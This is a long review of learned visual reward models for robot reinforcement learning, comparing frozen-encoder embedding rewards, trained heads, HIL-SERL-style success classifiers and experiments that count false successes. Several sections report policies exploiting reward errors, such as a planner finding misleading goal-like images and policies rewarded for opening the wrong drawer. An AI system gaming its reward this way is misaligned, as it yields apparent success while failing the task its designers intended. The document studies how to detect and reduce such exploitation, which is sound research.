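Because every expert frame must receive its share, the robot can't score well by copying only the easy part of the video. If the drawer is shut in the first half of the expert's video and open in the second, a robot that never opens it will have half its frames matched to pictures of an open drawer. But the formula doesn't take the order of the frames into account. A robot that opens the drawer and later shuts it could still match the video well, as long as the drawer is open half the time.

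An embedding reward uses the encoder's distances unchanged, whereas a trained head learns which features to use. Suppose the task is to open a drawer, and an encoder outputs just two numbers, how far the drawer is open (from 0 to 1) and the position of the arm (from 0 to 3). The goal image has the features (1, 3). If the arm moves to position 3 but leaves the drawer shut, the features are (0, 3) and the distance to the goal is 1. If the arm opens the drawer and then withdraws to position 0, the features are (1, 0) and the distance is 3. The failure gets the higher reward because it is closer to the goal, although a head that used only the first number would judge both cases correctly.

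A poor embedding reward suggests that the largest differences between feature vectors concern something other than the task. A head trained on the same encoder might still work, but with few labels it could easily rely on those differences. A good embedding reward is more informative, because a head can use the same separation.

The two constructions also behave differently under optimisation. An embedding reward reaches its maximum only when the features match the goal's, because a distance can't fall below zero. But a head's output can keep rising as a feature moves far outside the training range, as it did for very dark shadows in the two-feature classifier.

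### Fourteen encoders with one expert video per task

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods*, compared 14 frozen encoders on 21 simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave or picking up a can, with one expert demonstration per task. The policy first learned to copy the demonstration, then improved by reinforcement learning on the optimal-transport reward, while a second training term kept it close to the demonstration. The encoder's features were used both as the policy's input and to compute the reward. They ran each combination three times and averaged the middle half of the results to keep a few extreme runs from deciding the ranking.

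R3M had a success rate of 25%. Only MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, did worse, with a success rate close to zero. VIP and CLIP therefore ranked above R3M, but probably below the leaders. According to Hu and colleagues, all the encoders that did well had learned to give matching features to different views of the same image. MoCo v2, DINO and VICRegL learned this way, but VIP learned from the order of video frames and CLIP learned from captions.

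Those different views come from random crops, colour changes and similar edits, so part of the benefit comes from augmentation during pretraining. This augmentation probably makes the distance between two images depend more on the objects in them. Encoders that focused on matching small local regions, such as PixPro and DenseCL, did not do well, but VICRegL did well and learns both local and whole-image features.

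R3M's low ranking in the reinforcement-learning test is surprising because it was the best of the 14 encoders when policies imitated demonstrations. Its features evidently contain what a policy needs, so the problem was more likely the reward than the policy's input.

Hu and colleagues also looked for properties of the features that predicted success. For copying demonstrations, the predictor was how accurately a linear layer could read object and joint positions from the features. In a simulated kitchen, the layer's error had a correlation of −0.78 with the success rate. For the embedding reward, the predictor was nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet, which is how often a photograph is labelled correctly from the photographs with the most similar features. Among the encoders pretrained on ImageNet, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.91 with success. However, MAE scored only 27.4%, and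 a single encoder with both low accuracy and low success can raise such a correlation considerably.

The two properties differ in the same way as a trained head and an embedding reward. A linear layer can amplify a weak feature and ignore a strong one, while nearest-neighbour labelling uses the encoder's distances unchanged. R3M could therefore be a better basis for a trained head than its 25% suggests, but Hu and colleagues did not train one.

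Hu and colleagues investigated MAE's failure by matching frames between two expert videos of the same door-opening task. Optimal transport paired frames from the same stage of the task when it used MoCo v2 features, but with MAE features nearly every frame matched every other equally well. They suspect that MAE's feature vectors all point in similar directions. If every cosine lay between 0.98 and 1, for example, the cost of matching an open door to a shut one could never exceed 0.02, and the policy would have almost nothing to learn from.

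In *Sensorimotor Alignment* (October 2026), Xie, Qian and colleagues re-evaluated the same 14 encoders with a measure that requires no policy training. They took one image from each of 6,000 recorded robot episodes. For each image, they found the ten others with the most similar encoder features and the ten others followed by the most similar arm movements. An encoder scores higher the more these two groups overlap.

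The measure had a correlation of 0.77 with success on the embedding reward, but with only 14 encoders, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.92. Its correlation with success at imitation learning was 0.68 with very few demonstrations and 0.24 with the most. With reinforcement learning on the true reward, there was no positive correlation. Xie and colleagues conclude that the measure is useful when a method depends directly on the frozen features, and that extra demonstrations let a policy compensate for weaker features. The results on the true reward were also very noisy. In Hu and colleagues' study, R3M's success rate on the true reward differed by about 25 percentage points between two sets of six runs.

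An engineer could use this measure to shortlist encoders before any robot training. It is less informative about false positives, because similar movements can have different outcomes. For example, an arm moves in almost the same way whether it pulls a drawer open or its fingers slip off the handle, so an encoder could score well while barely distinguishing the two outcomes.

### VIP's distance to a goal image

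VIP's middling rank is odd, because its pretraining was meant to make distances usable as rewards. In their own tests, Ma and colleagues found that it clearly outperformed R3M, CLIP, MoCo and an ordinary ImageNet classifier on 12 tasks in a simulated kitchen. Each task was filmed from three angles and specified by a goal image. The robot started either near the relevant object or, in a harder version, above the stove.

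In one test, a planner chose actions by simulating 32 sequences of 12 actions at every step and favouring those whose last image was closest to the goal in feature space. With VIP's reward, the planner solved about 30% of the tasks, and it made real progress in the harder version only with that reward.

Ma and colleagues then gave the planner more sequences to choose from. VIP's success rate rose to 44%, but the rates for R3M and the ImageNet encoder often fell. The planner was evidently exploiting the reward by finding images that were close to the goal by the encoder's measure but did not show success. With several of the other encoders, the robot's joints were on average further from their positions in the goal image after planning than at the start.

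Plots of the embedding reward against the true reward show where VIP and R3M went wrong. The true reward was a carefully tuned formula based on the positions of the robot and the object. For VIP, the two rewards were highly correlated from at least one camera angle on 8 of the 12 tasks, with R² reaching 0.95, but no angle gave a high correlation on the other four. Both encoders also had regions where the feature distance was good but the true reward was low, a problem Ma and colleagues describe as much more severe for R3M. The images came from the planner's attempts, so the plots cover states that the planner reached through optimisation.

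Part of VIP's advantage seems to come from smoother distances. In a successful demonstration, most steps should bring the robot closer to the final frame. On recordings of a real robot, the distance to that frame increased at 24% of steps with VIP, 32% with R3M, 37% with the ImageNet classifier, 38% with MoCo and 44% with CLIP. A reward based on CLIP distances would therefore have penalised nearly half the steps of a correct demonstration. These increases matter less for a head that only has to recognise the final state.

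The pretraining videos don't explain the difference, because R3M learned from the same videos as VIP. Ma and colleagues also trained versions of MoCo and MAE on them, and these did poorly as rewards too. The general quality of the features doesn't explain it either, because R3M did slightly better than VIP when policies used the encoders only as input for copying demonstrations (55.9% success versus 53.6%).

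MoCo did badly in these tests but was among the leaders in Hu and colleagues' comparison, which suggests that the reward formula matters as much as the encoder. Hu and colleagues compared the angles between feature vectors, whereas VIP's pretraining shapes the straight-line distances between them. Their optimal-transport reward also gives the robot expert frames to match at every stage, so it matters less whether the distance to the final frame falls smoothly. Their policies began by copying a demonstration, a start that Ma and colleagues' planner did not have.

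Ma and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning, using VIP for both the reward and the policy's input, and about 40% of attempts succeeded. With the same input but the true reward, which in this test was given only on success, the robot never succeeded. A learned reward that rose gradually had the same advantage in Żołna and colleagues' experiments.

Ma and colleagues recorded about 20 demonstrations per task on a real robot arm (for closing the drawer, 10 demonstrations and 20 failures). They then trained a policy to copy the recordings, either weighting all steps equally or giving more weight to steps with a high embedding reward. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

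| Task | VIP, equal weights | VIP, weighted by reward | R3M, equal weights | R3M, weighted by reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Place a toy melon on a plate | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Even R3M's reward helped with the two pushing tasks, although the planner had exploited it in simulation. Here the reward only reweighted recorded steps, so the robot could not search for new images with misleadingly high scores. An encoder trained from scratch with VIP's objective on the demonstrations alone failed on every task.

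VIP can express only goals that can be shown in an image. Its distance between two images is also the same in both directions, so breaking a cup would count as being as hard as putting it back together. Ma and colleagues saw no practical harm from this symmetry in their tasks.

### The same frozen encoder, used to predict rewards or to measure distances

*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared a trained head with embedding rewards on the same task, in which a simulated robot arm had to push two objects into a goal region together rather than one at a time. The true reward was the negative sum of two distances, one from the goal to the farther object and the other between the two objects. Every policy received exact positions from the simulator as input, so only the reward differed.

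The reward predictor took an image and output a number. It was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and training changed only the last linear layer. It learned from 150 rankings of three videos each, which a program generated from the true reward to simulate human preferences. This setup is close to a reward classifier with a small head on a frozen encoder, except that the labels were rankings rather than successes and failures.

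Tian and colleagues call their own method representation-aligned preference-based learning (RAPL). It used the same encoder and the same 150 rankings, and it too trained only a last linear layer, which reduced each image to 32 numbers. But this layer learned distances instead of rewards. For videos i, j and k, ranked from best to worst, training raises the probability

P = e^(−d(i,j)) / (e^(−d(i,j)) + e^(−d(i,k))),

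where d is the optimal-transport cost between two videos. This moves the second-best video closer to the best one and the worst video further away. The layer then stays fixed during reinforcement learning, and the robot's reward comes from matching its video to the nearest of ten expert videos.

Policies trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 70% of the time, as did those trained on the true reward. Policies trained on the reward predictor succeeded no more than about 10% of the time. The same was true of policies trained on optimal-transport rewards from R3M, the unaltered ImageNet encoder and MVP, a version of MAE pretrained for robot control. Fine-tuning MVP on images of the task did not help, and neither did training an encoder on 500 demonstrations to recognise how far the task had progressed.

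Tian and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between each reward and the true reward over the moments in 100 recorded videos. A correlation of 1 means the two rewards put the moments in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Reward | Pushing together | Pushing together, different arm | Pushing together with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Reward predictor | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
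| MVP | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| MVP, fine-tuned | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet encoder | −0.09 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| R3M | 0.03 | −0.14 | −0.17 |

RAPL and the unaltered ImageNet encoder used the same pretrained network, the same reward formula and the same expert videos. Retraining one linear layer raised the correlation from −0.09 to 0.59 and the success rate from about 10% to about 70%. The frozen features must therefore have already contained enough information about the objects' positions, but other differences outweighed that information in the raw distances, as the arm's position did in the two-number example.

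The predictor had access to the same features but still failed, because the policy learned to exploit its head. After 350 rounds of policy training, the predicted reward was high but the true success rate remained near zero. The predictor's correlation of 0.38 on recorded videos gave little indication of this failure, since RAPL's correlation was only 0.59 and its policies did as well as those trained on the true reward.

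Attention maps show how much each part of the picture contributes to the final features. They are suggestive at best about what the head relied on, because an area can contribute to the features without raising the reward. The predictor's map was brightest on irrelevant areas such as the robot arm and the background. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of rankings to 300, some weight moved to the objects but much stayed on the arm, and the policy improved slightly. RAPL's map, from 150 rankings, was brightest on the objects, the point of contact and the goal region.

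Tian and colleagues' explanation is that 150 rankings are too few to teach a network both which features matter and how to turn them into a reward. RAPL uses the rankings only to learn the features, because its reward formula is fixed. That formula also uses ten expert videos, which the predictor never received. The videos alone can't explain RAPL's result, because the other embedding rewards used them too. They may still have kept the policy from exploiting RAPL's reward, which is highest only when the robot's features match an expert's, whereas the predictor's output could be highest for behaviour unlike any expert's.

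RAPL's success rate was about 65% with 100 rankings, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. In a much simpler environment of flat coloured shapes, the predictor was competitive, so a head with one trained layer can work when the images are simple.

In the harder task in the last column of the table, the robot had to push two oblong blocks together and leave the cubes alone. The blocks' colours varied but were irrelevant. RAPL reached about 65%, again level with the true reward, and the alternatives again stayed at or below about 10%. For the middle column, Tian and colleagues trained the rewards on videos of one arm and used them to train a different one. RAPL's policies again did about as well as those trained on the true reward, while the others hardly ever succeeded.

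All these tasks depend on how the robot reaches the goal as well as on the final state. Pushing the objects one at a time also fills the goal region, so a reward that tracks only progress towards the final picture is at a disadvantage. When Tian and colleagues removed the preference for keeping objects together in the simple world, the encoder trained to recognise progress did about as well as RAPL. R3M's 10% here may likewise understate how well it would do on a task like opening a drawer.

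Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, ran the comparison on a real robot arm with human judgements. The arm had to lift a cup by its handle, place a fork in a bowl without touching the tines, and pick up a bag of chips by its edges. A person ranked videos 20 times per task. Each learned reward then produced 200 further rankings of the policy's own behaviour, and the policy trained on those rankings. The table gives the share of 15 set-ups in which the person approved of the result.

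| Reward | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Reward predictor, 20 human rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Reward predictor, 60 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| R3M | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| MVP | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With three times as many rankings, the predictor came close to RAPL on two of the three tasks. A difference of 0.1 could easily be chance with 15 set-ups. These experiments were an easier test of the reward than the simulated ones, because it only had to rank behaviour the policy already produced. R3M's reward still made the robot perform worse on two tasks.

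### A head trained on exact rewards

*Rewarding DINO*, published in March 2026, reports much better results with a trained head. Its encoder is a frozen DINOv3, a small vision network with 21 million weights. The input is two 512-by-512 images, one from a camera on the gripper. DINOv3 divides each image into a grid of 1,024 patches and outputs 384 numbers for each patch. A small trainable layer reduces these to four per patch, so the head receives 4,096 numbers per image, each tied to a particular patch.

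The head has four layers and more than two million weights, about a thousand times as many as a linear head on a ResNet-50. A second frozen network encodes the instruction. Its output rescales and shifts the head's activations, so one head can serve many tasks.

The training labels are exact rewards from the simulator. For two images with true rewards r₀ and r₁ and predicted scores s₀ and s₁, the loss is

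log(1 + exp(−y(s₀ − s₁)/τ)),

where y is 1 if r₀ is larger and −1 if r₁ is larger, and τ controls how sharply the loss punishes a wrong order. The head therefore learns which of two states is better, not whether the task is complete. The paper says plainly that the model does not detect success, so an engineer would need something else to decide when the drawer is open.

The data contain 169,018 distinct steps from 24 simulated tasks and one cube-lifting task. They include expert runs and random movements. The random movements matter because a policy that learns from scratch begins by moving almost at random. On newly collected runs of the training tasks, the model ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy was lower for larger differences. According to the paper, this is because two nearly identical pictures can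 have very different rewards, for example just before and just after an object slips from the gripper. Those pictures are also the most likely to cause false positives. The model ordered pairs less accurately in random runs than in expert runs.

In a test of transfer to a new task, the model was trained on opening a drawer and evaluated on closing one. The share of correctly ordered pairs fell from 0.93 to 0.51, close to chance, and the rank correlation within each run fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The paper attributes this to the simulator's reward for closing, which is nearly always zero during random movement, while the model's output varies continuously. That could explain the drop in rank correlation. It explains the 0.51 less well if this evaluation, like the main test, left out pairs with nearly equal rewards. On expert runs alone, the rank correlation fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. In one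 plotted expert run, however, the predicted reward started high, fell as the arm moved away from the drawer and peaked when the drawer closed.

Transfer from simulation to a real robot is harder to judge. The model was trained on simulated versions of a cube-lifting task, seen from many camera angles, and then tested on expert recordings of a real arm lifting a cube. Its predicted reward followed a plausible course, but there was no true reward to compare it with. With only expert recordings, the test also does not show how the model would score a failed grasp.

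For policy training, *Rewarding DINO* used eight of the tasks on which it had trained the model, and gave the policies the simulator's positions instead of images. The policies earned a true reward for success, and the model supplied only an additional reward for progress:

F = γm(s′) − m(s).

Here m is the model's score, s and s′ are successive states, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The discounted sum of these rewards over an episode of T steps is γᵀm(s_T) − m(s₀), because the intermediate terms cancel. Ignoring the discount, if the gripper finds a false positive that raises the score from 0.2 to 0.9, the policy gains 0.7 once and nothing for staying there. If the score itself were the reward, 100 steps at the false positive would give a total reward of 90.

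With this combination, policies learned most of the eight tasks within a million steps. Policies trained on the simulator's full reward also learned most of them, but those trained on the true success signal alone learned only some, such as closing a window. None learned the assembly task. In theory, adding a reward of this form does not change the best policy, but according to the paper, this guarantee does not strictly hold when the score is computed from an image that shows only part of the scene.

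### Why this head did better than the predictor on ImageNet features

The amount and quality of the labels are probably the main reason. Tian and colleagues' predictor was trained on 150 rankings of whole videos, which don't show which moment made one video better than another. *Rewarding DINO* used exact rewards for 169,018 steps, which give more than 900 million pairs to compare. Its random runs also covered many of the states that an untrained policy visits. Nobody has such labels on a real robot, so the result shows what frozen features can support with nearly unlimited supervision.

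The grid of patches may also have helped. ResNet-18 averages its features over the whole picture, which blurs the positions of objects, and both studies used rewards that depend on those positions. But RAPL reached 70% with the same averaged features, so averaging cannot fully explain the predictor's failure. *Rewarding DINO* also had a much newer encoder and a second camera. Its policies trained on familiar tasks with standard rewards, whereas Tian and colleagues' robot had to do the task in a preferred way. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

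The two policies also had very different opportunities to exploit errors in their rewards. Tian and colleagues' policy trained on the predictor's output alone, so no other signal corrected the policy when that output was wrong. In *Rewarding DINO*, the simulator's success signal was always correct, and the head only added a bonus for progress. A real robot would usually need a success classifier to supply that signal, and the policy could then exploit the classifier.

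## What builders of working robot systems report

HIL-SERL, a system for training real robot arms with human help, relies on a success classifier of this kind. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the system to train policies for inserting a memory card, assembling a shelf, fitting a timing belt and flipping an object in a pan, among other tasks. All the final policies had a success rate of 100%, and most took 1 to 2.5 hours to train. Reports like this show that a small image classifier can work as a reward on a real robot. They are weaker evidence about the effects of augmentation and pretraining, because builders adopt many measures together and seldom test the system with one removed.

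### The HIL-SERL recipe

The engineer first chooses cameras for the task, crops each picture to the area of interest and resizes it to 128 by 128 pixels. This crop is the same for every image, unlike the random crops used in augmentation, so the classifier cannot learn to rely on a cup that stands outside it. Cropping also shows small parts in more detail. If 128 pixels span half a metre, each pixel covers 3.9 millimetres, but if they span ten centimetres, each covers 0.8 millimetres (assuming the camera is sharp enough). The extra detail could let the classifier detect that a memory card is not fully in its slot.

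An operator steers the robot through the task with a 3D mouse and presses a button when the task is complete. The images recorded at that point get the label 1, and all others get 0. A typical set has 200 successes and 1,000 failures. It comes from about ten runs of ten seconds each and takes around five minutes to collect.

Luo and colleagues' reward classifier consists of a ResNet-10 (a small image network pretrained on ImageNet) and a two-layer head. They train it with cross-entropy loss for 100 iterations, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0003. They call the ResNet-10 a feature extractor but do not state whether its weights stay frozen. They list random crops among the settings for training the policy but give no augmentation settings for the classifier, so it is unclear whether the classifier used augmentation.

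For some tasks, the operator also records false positives and missed successes and adds them to the training set with the correct labels. With the memory card, a false positive might be a card resting on the slot at a slight angle.

HIL-SERL gives the policy a reward of 1 when the classifier predicts success and 0 otherwise, whereas SERL, the same group's earlier package, used a log-probability. Raising the classifier's output from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore adds no reward if both count as failures. This leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit, but it also removes the gradual guidance that a log-probability can give. People supply that guidance instead, by recording 20 to 30 demonstrations before training for most tasks and taking over the controls when the robot gets stuck. Half of every training batch comes from these demonstrations and corrections. The operator intervenes often at first and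 not at all by the end of training.

The table shows the set-up for six of the tasks.

| Task | Policy's cameras | Classifier's cameras | Classifier accuracy | Steps of policy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 2 wrist | 2 wrist | 97% | 32,000 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2 wrist, 1 side | 1 side | 96% | 50,000 |
| Hand an object to another arm | 2 wrist, 1 side | 1 side | 99% | 43,000 |
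| Fit a timing belt | 2 wrist, 2 side | 2 side | 96% | 108,000 |
| Mount the top of a shelf | 3 side | 3 side | 95% | 18,000 |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 wrist, 1 side | 1 wrist | 97% | 25,000 |

In four of these tasks, the classifier uses fewer cameras than the policy. Leaving out a camera removes every shortcut visible only from that camera, but it can also hide failures that the other cameras miss.

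These high accuracies are compatible with quite different false-positive rates. Suppose the evaluation images have the same mix of five failures to one success as the training images. A classifier that labelled every image a failure would then be 83% accurate. A classifier with 97% accuracy could wrongly accept anywhere from zero to 3.6% of failures, depending on how its errors divide between the two classes. If each failed image had an independent 3.6% chance of being accepted, 97% of failed 100-step episodes would contain at least one false reward, and even with a 0.1% chance per image, nearly 10% would.

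The policies could hardly have learned the tasks so well if false rewards had been that common, so the errors were probably not spread at random. Many may have come from the moments just before the operator pressed the button, when the task was almost complete and the images looked much like successes. Errors there do little harm, because a robot that learns to reach that point is about to finish the task anyway. A much rarer error could do more harm if it rewarded the robot for stopping somewhere else.

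The computer assembly also had a check that didn't depend on the classifier. The computer booted up after the robot ran the policies for the memory card, the solid-state drive and the USB cable in sequence.

HIL-SERL's classifiers did much better at assembly than the general-purpose detectors that Navasardyan and colleagues tested. The results aren't directly comparable, because each HIL-SERL classifier judged one task in the laboratory where the engineer had collected its training images. That narrower problem is easier, and it is the only one an engineer has to solve to get a reward for one fixed workstation.

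Luo and colleagues did not use a classifier for every task. When the robot had to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, a person judged each attempt. Their earlier work, SERL, used a hand-written reward for inserting a circuit board, because the gripper held the board rigidly and its position showed whether the board was in place. Using such a measurement, where one is available, avoids the problem of visual shortcuts.

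### What the open toolkits provide

LeRobot, an open robotics library from the company Hugging Face, includes HIL-SERL. Hugging Face's *Train RL in Simulation* explains how to practise the method on a simulated arm that picks up a cube while a person corrects it with a gamepad or keyboard. One user's project, *banana in pot hilserl*, has a success classifier in LeRobot's format, with a small head trained offline on a frozen ResNet-10 encoder.

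The example in the *Reward Model Guide* for RLinf, another toolkit, instead uses a larger network, ResNet-18, with pretraining switched off and images of 128 by 128 pixels. *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)*, also from RLinf, describes training a ResNet reward model from scratch for a real Franka arm. The toolkit also supports vision-language models as rewards.

RLinf's example configuration and LeRobot thus differ on pretraining for much the same task, but neither choice is evidence of whether pretraining is needed. RLinf's image classifier has a setting for pretraining, so an engineer could train it both ways on the same images and compare the errors. This would take little work, but it would measure held-out accuracy rather than how easily a policy could exploit the classifier.

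Some users enter rewards by hand instead of training a classifier. Kim, Saha and colleagues, in *Learnings from deploying Human in the Loop Reinforcement Learning (HIL-SERL) on SO-101*, describe doing this by keyboard while running LeRobot's version on a low-cost arm. After they confined the arm to a small space around the cube, it learned a working policy in about 40 minutes. For a run that short, with a person already watching, pressing a key may be less work than building a classifier. They noticed that shadows seemed to confuse the policy, though they weren't sure whether the robot was following the shadow or the reverse. A reward classifier trained on the same camera images could have had similar trouble.

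### Systems that update the classifier during training

HIL-SERL's classifier stays fixed while the policy trains. Three other systems keep training theirs, using the policy's own images as failures, as in VICE. The first, from Singh and colleagues, also queries a person for labels. The second, from *REBOOT* (Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues, 2023), trained a four-fingered robot hand to turn objects to a required angle. The third, MEDAL++, from *Self-Improving Robots* (Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), lets an arm practise by alternately doing and undoing a task.

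| System | Success examples per task | Classifier's image network | Regularisers on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 80 images, plus successes found by queries | small, trained from scratch | mixup |
| REBOOT | 400 images | starts from ImageNet weights | mixup, gradient penalty, dropout, label smoothing |
| MEDAL++ | last frames of 50 demonstrations | trained from scratch | crops, shifts, mixup, spectral normalisation |

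**Label queries.** Singh and colleagues first asked a person to label the images on which the classifier was least certain, a standard way to get by with few labels. This didn't work well, because the errors that matter most in a reward are failures that the classifier scores highly. They switched to asking about the highest-scoring images. The questions covered 0.2% to 0.4% of the steps in a run.

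They also tested the queries without using the policy's other images as failures. The robot then succeeded in 60% of trials with the mug, all trials with the cloth and none with the books. With the policy's images but no queries, it had succeeded more often with the books than with the mug, so the two sources of labels worked best together.

In the combined system, the queries protect true successes rather than catching false positives, as they do in the other version. Every image from the policy already counts as a failure, so a "no" from the person adds nothing, but a "yes" adds the image to the success examples. Without that answer, the classifier would learn to reject the policy's real successes along with its failures.

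Singh and colleagues also compared results with and without mixup in simulation. They used α = 1, which makes every mixing weight between 0 and 1 equally likely. Mixup greatly improved performance at opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly worsened it at pushing a mug. They report this as part of tuning their settings and give no scores. Neither of the other two papers tests its classifier with and without the regularisers.

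REBOOT (Hu et al.) calls strong regularisation with mixup and a gradient penalty "essential" for keeping the classifier stable on images, and says it also gives the policy a smoother reward. The paper doesn't report how training went without mixup or the gradient penalty, and the classifier also had a pretrained network, dropout and label smoothing, so these claims are based on the team's experience rather than a measured effect.

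They collected success images in a way that resembles augmentation on the robot itself. They placed the object in the palm at the required angle, closed the fingers for a second, let the hand move randomly for another second and a half, and repeated this until they had 400 images. This varies the finger positions in ways that shifting or recolouring a photograph can't reproduce.

REBOOT also reuses recordings from other objects to speed up learning. A classifier trained to recognise a black pipe at the right angle would give almost no reward to any image of a toy football, so Hu and colleagues kept the rewards that each object's own classifier had assigned earlier. These rewards, including any false positives, stay fixed while the new policy trains.

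The hand eventually turned a three-pronged object to within five degrees of the target in about 80% of attempts, compared with 60% for the pipe and 30% for the football. Hu and colleagues suggest that the football's low rate was due to lost practice time rather than the reward, because the robot often failed to pick the ball up between attempts.

In MEDAL++, Sharma and colleagues regularise the classifier heavily because, early in training, telling the robot's clumsy attempts from an expert's final frames is much easier than doing the task. The classifier can then separate the two so well that its reward becomes uninformative, as happened to Żołna and colleagues' baseline. Sharma and colleagues also update the classifier less often than the policy to keep the classifier from improving too much faster.

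A real robot arm practised each task for 10 to 30 hours, sometimes unattended for several hours. The table compares the resulting policies with policies trained only to copy the demonstrations, using 50 trials each.

| Task | Copying demonstrations | After practice with MEDAL++ |
|---|---|---|
| Hang a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Cover a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Insert a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

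Long unattended runs test a reward more severely than HIL-SERL's shorter runs, in which an operator can steer the robot away from a false positive. MEDAL++'s gains suggest that its policy did not learn mainly to exploit errors in the reward. But MEDAL++ also has a training term that keeps the policy close to the demonstrations, and it draws extra training data from them.

In simulation, Sharma and colleagues tested the system without these two measures. Both mattered more when the reward was learned, and could even lower final performance when the true reward was used. They suspect this is because the learned reward is noisier. This fits the theoretical argument for penalising a policy that moves far from known behaviour, and it means that a learned reward may be usable partly because the policy is constrained. The full MEDAL++ system did about as well with the learned reward as with the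 true one in two simulated tasks.

### A sock that defeated the classifier

A learned reward worked on the tasks described above, but in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) describe a task where it did not. They wanted a robot to fold socks, keep recordings of its successful attempts and learn from those by imitation. The classifier only had to sort finished attempts into successes and failures, which is easier than serving as a reward in reinforcement learning.

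One team first wrote rules based on a sock's shape and area, which had false-positive and false-negative rates of about 20%. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the last five images of each run, using 301 successful and 438 failed runs. The network's validation error was still about 15%.

An error of that size matters more when the robot usually fails. The folding policy succeeded about 30% of the time. If the classifier mislabels 15% of successes and 15% of failures, then out of 100 attempts it accepts about 26 of the 30 good folds and 10 or 11 of the 70 bad ones. Roughly 29% of the recordings it accepts would be failures. With the hand-written rules, the share would be 37%.

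More labels of the same kind might not have helped much. The sock classifier had about three times as many training images as a typical HIL-SERL classifier, and they came from more than 700 runs instead of about ten. A common mistake was a sock folded twice into a Z, which is hard to tell from a correct fold without depth information. If two outcomes look nearly the same to the camera, no augmentation or encoder can recover the difference. People also found some attempts hard to label.

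Mirchandani and colleagues don't say whether the ResNet-18 started from pretrained weights or was trained on augmented images, so the result isn't a test of either remedy. They changed the task instead. They tried a shorter, stiffer sock and a table with more friction, but too many cases were still unclear, so they switched to hanging an oven mitt on a hook. A simple rule was enough for that task. Certain pixels near the hook had to show the right colour while the gripper stayed open for five steps. They checked by hand that the rule's error rate was close to zero.

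### Why builders still collect failures and ask people

HIL-SERL gives the most direct evidence that a reward classifier can still make errors with a pretrained encoder. Its builders used a network pretrained on ImageNet, but for some tasks they still had to collect false positives and missed successes to train the classifier further. For other tasks they apparently did not, so the first 1,200 or so images may sometimes be enough. The extra recordings are quick to make, so an engineer might also collect them as a precaution.

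The inference is weaker for REBOOT and MEDAL++, because both used the policy's images as failures from the start and never tried a fixed classifier with the same regularisers. Both papers say that the builders expected exploitation, but neither shows that regularisation had failed to prevent it. In all three systems that update the classifier, the builders say they use mixup and similar methods mainly for a smooth reward or stable training. They rely on the added failures, and in one system also on people, to deal with false positives. This makes sense because augmentation adds no new kinds of failure.

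The agreement between these systems is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the projects share authors. Sergey Levine co-wrote SERL, HIL-SERL, REBOOT and the papers by Singh and colleagues. Chelsea Finn co-wrote MEDAL++, SERL and the papers by Singh and colleagues. Methods pass from one project to the next in such a group, so this is closer to one tradition than to five independent discoveries.

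In 2019, Singh and colleagues' robot failed every trial with a fixed classifier, whereas five years later HIL-SERL's policies succeeded every time with one. Pretraining may have contributed, but HIL-SERL also used cropped images, failures recorded by an operator, demonstrations, human corrections and an all-or-nothing reward. Any of these could explain much of the difference, and the tasks were different too.

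A fairly small experiment could separate two of these causes. An engineer could train HIL-SERL's memory-card classifier with and without pretrained weights, and with and without the extra false positives, then train a policy on each of the four versions. At an hour and a half per policy and three repeats, this would take 18 hours of robot time. A person would have to judge the attempts independently, because neither the classifier's accuracy before policy training nor the final success rate shows how many failures the classifier rewarded during training.

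## Experiments that count false successes as a policy is optimised

Counting how often a policy earns reward for failing requires a record of the true outcome that is independent of the reward model. *CriticHack* gets this record from a simulator, which tracks every object while a policy trains on a reward computed from camera images. The rewards come mainly from Robometer and RoboReward, two large models fine-tuned on robot videos. The experiments also include LIV, which computes an embedding reward from images and text, and a small classifier on frozen features.

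### Opening the wrong drawer

In the main task, a simulated arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already slightly open. An execution succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. It is a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer ends less open than that and the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. Everything else is an "other failure", and in most of these the robot makes little progress of any kind.

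The initial policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. In 512 test executions, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. The researchers then trained it for 5,040 episodes. The only reward was the probability of success that Robometer computes from eight frames of each episode. For comparison, they trained the same policy in the same way with the true opening of the middle drawer as the reward. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over three to five runs per reward.

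| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True drawer opening | +13.9 | +1.6 |

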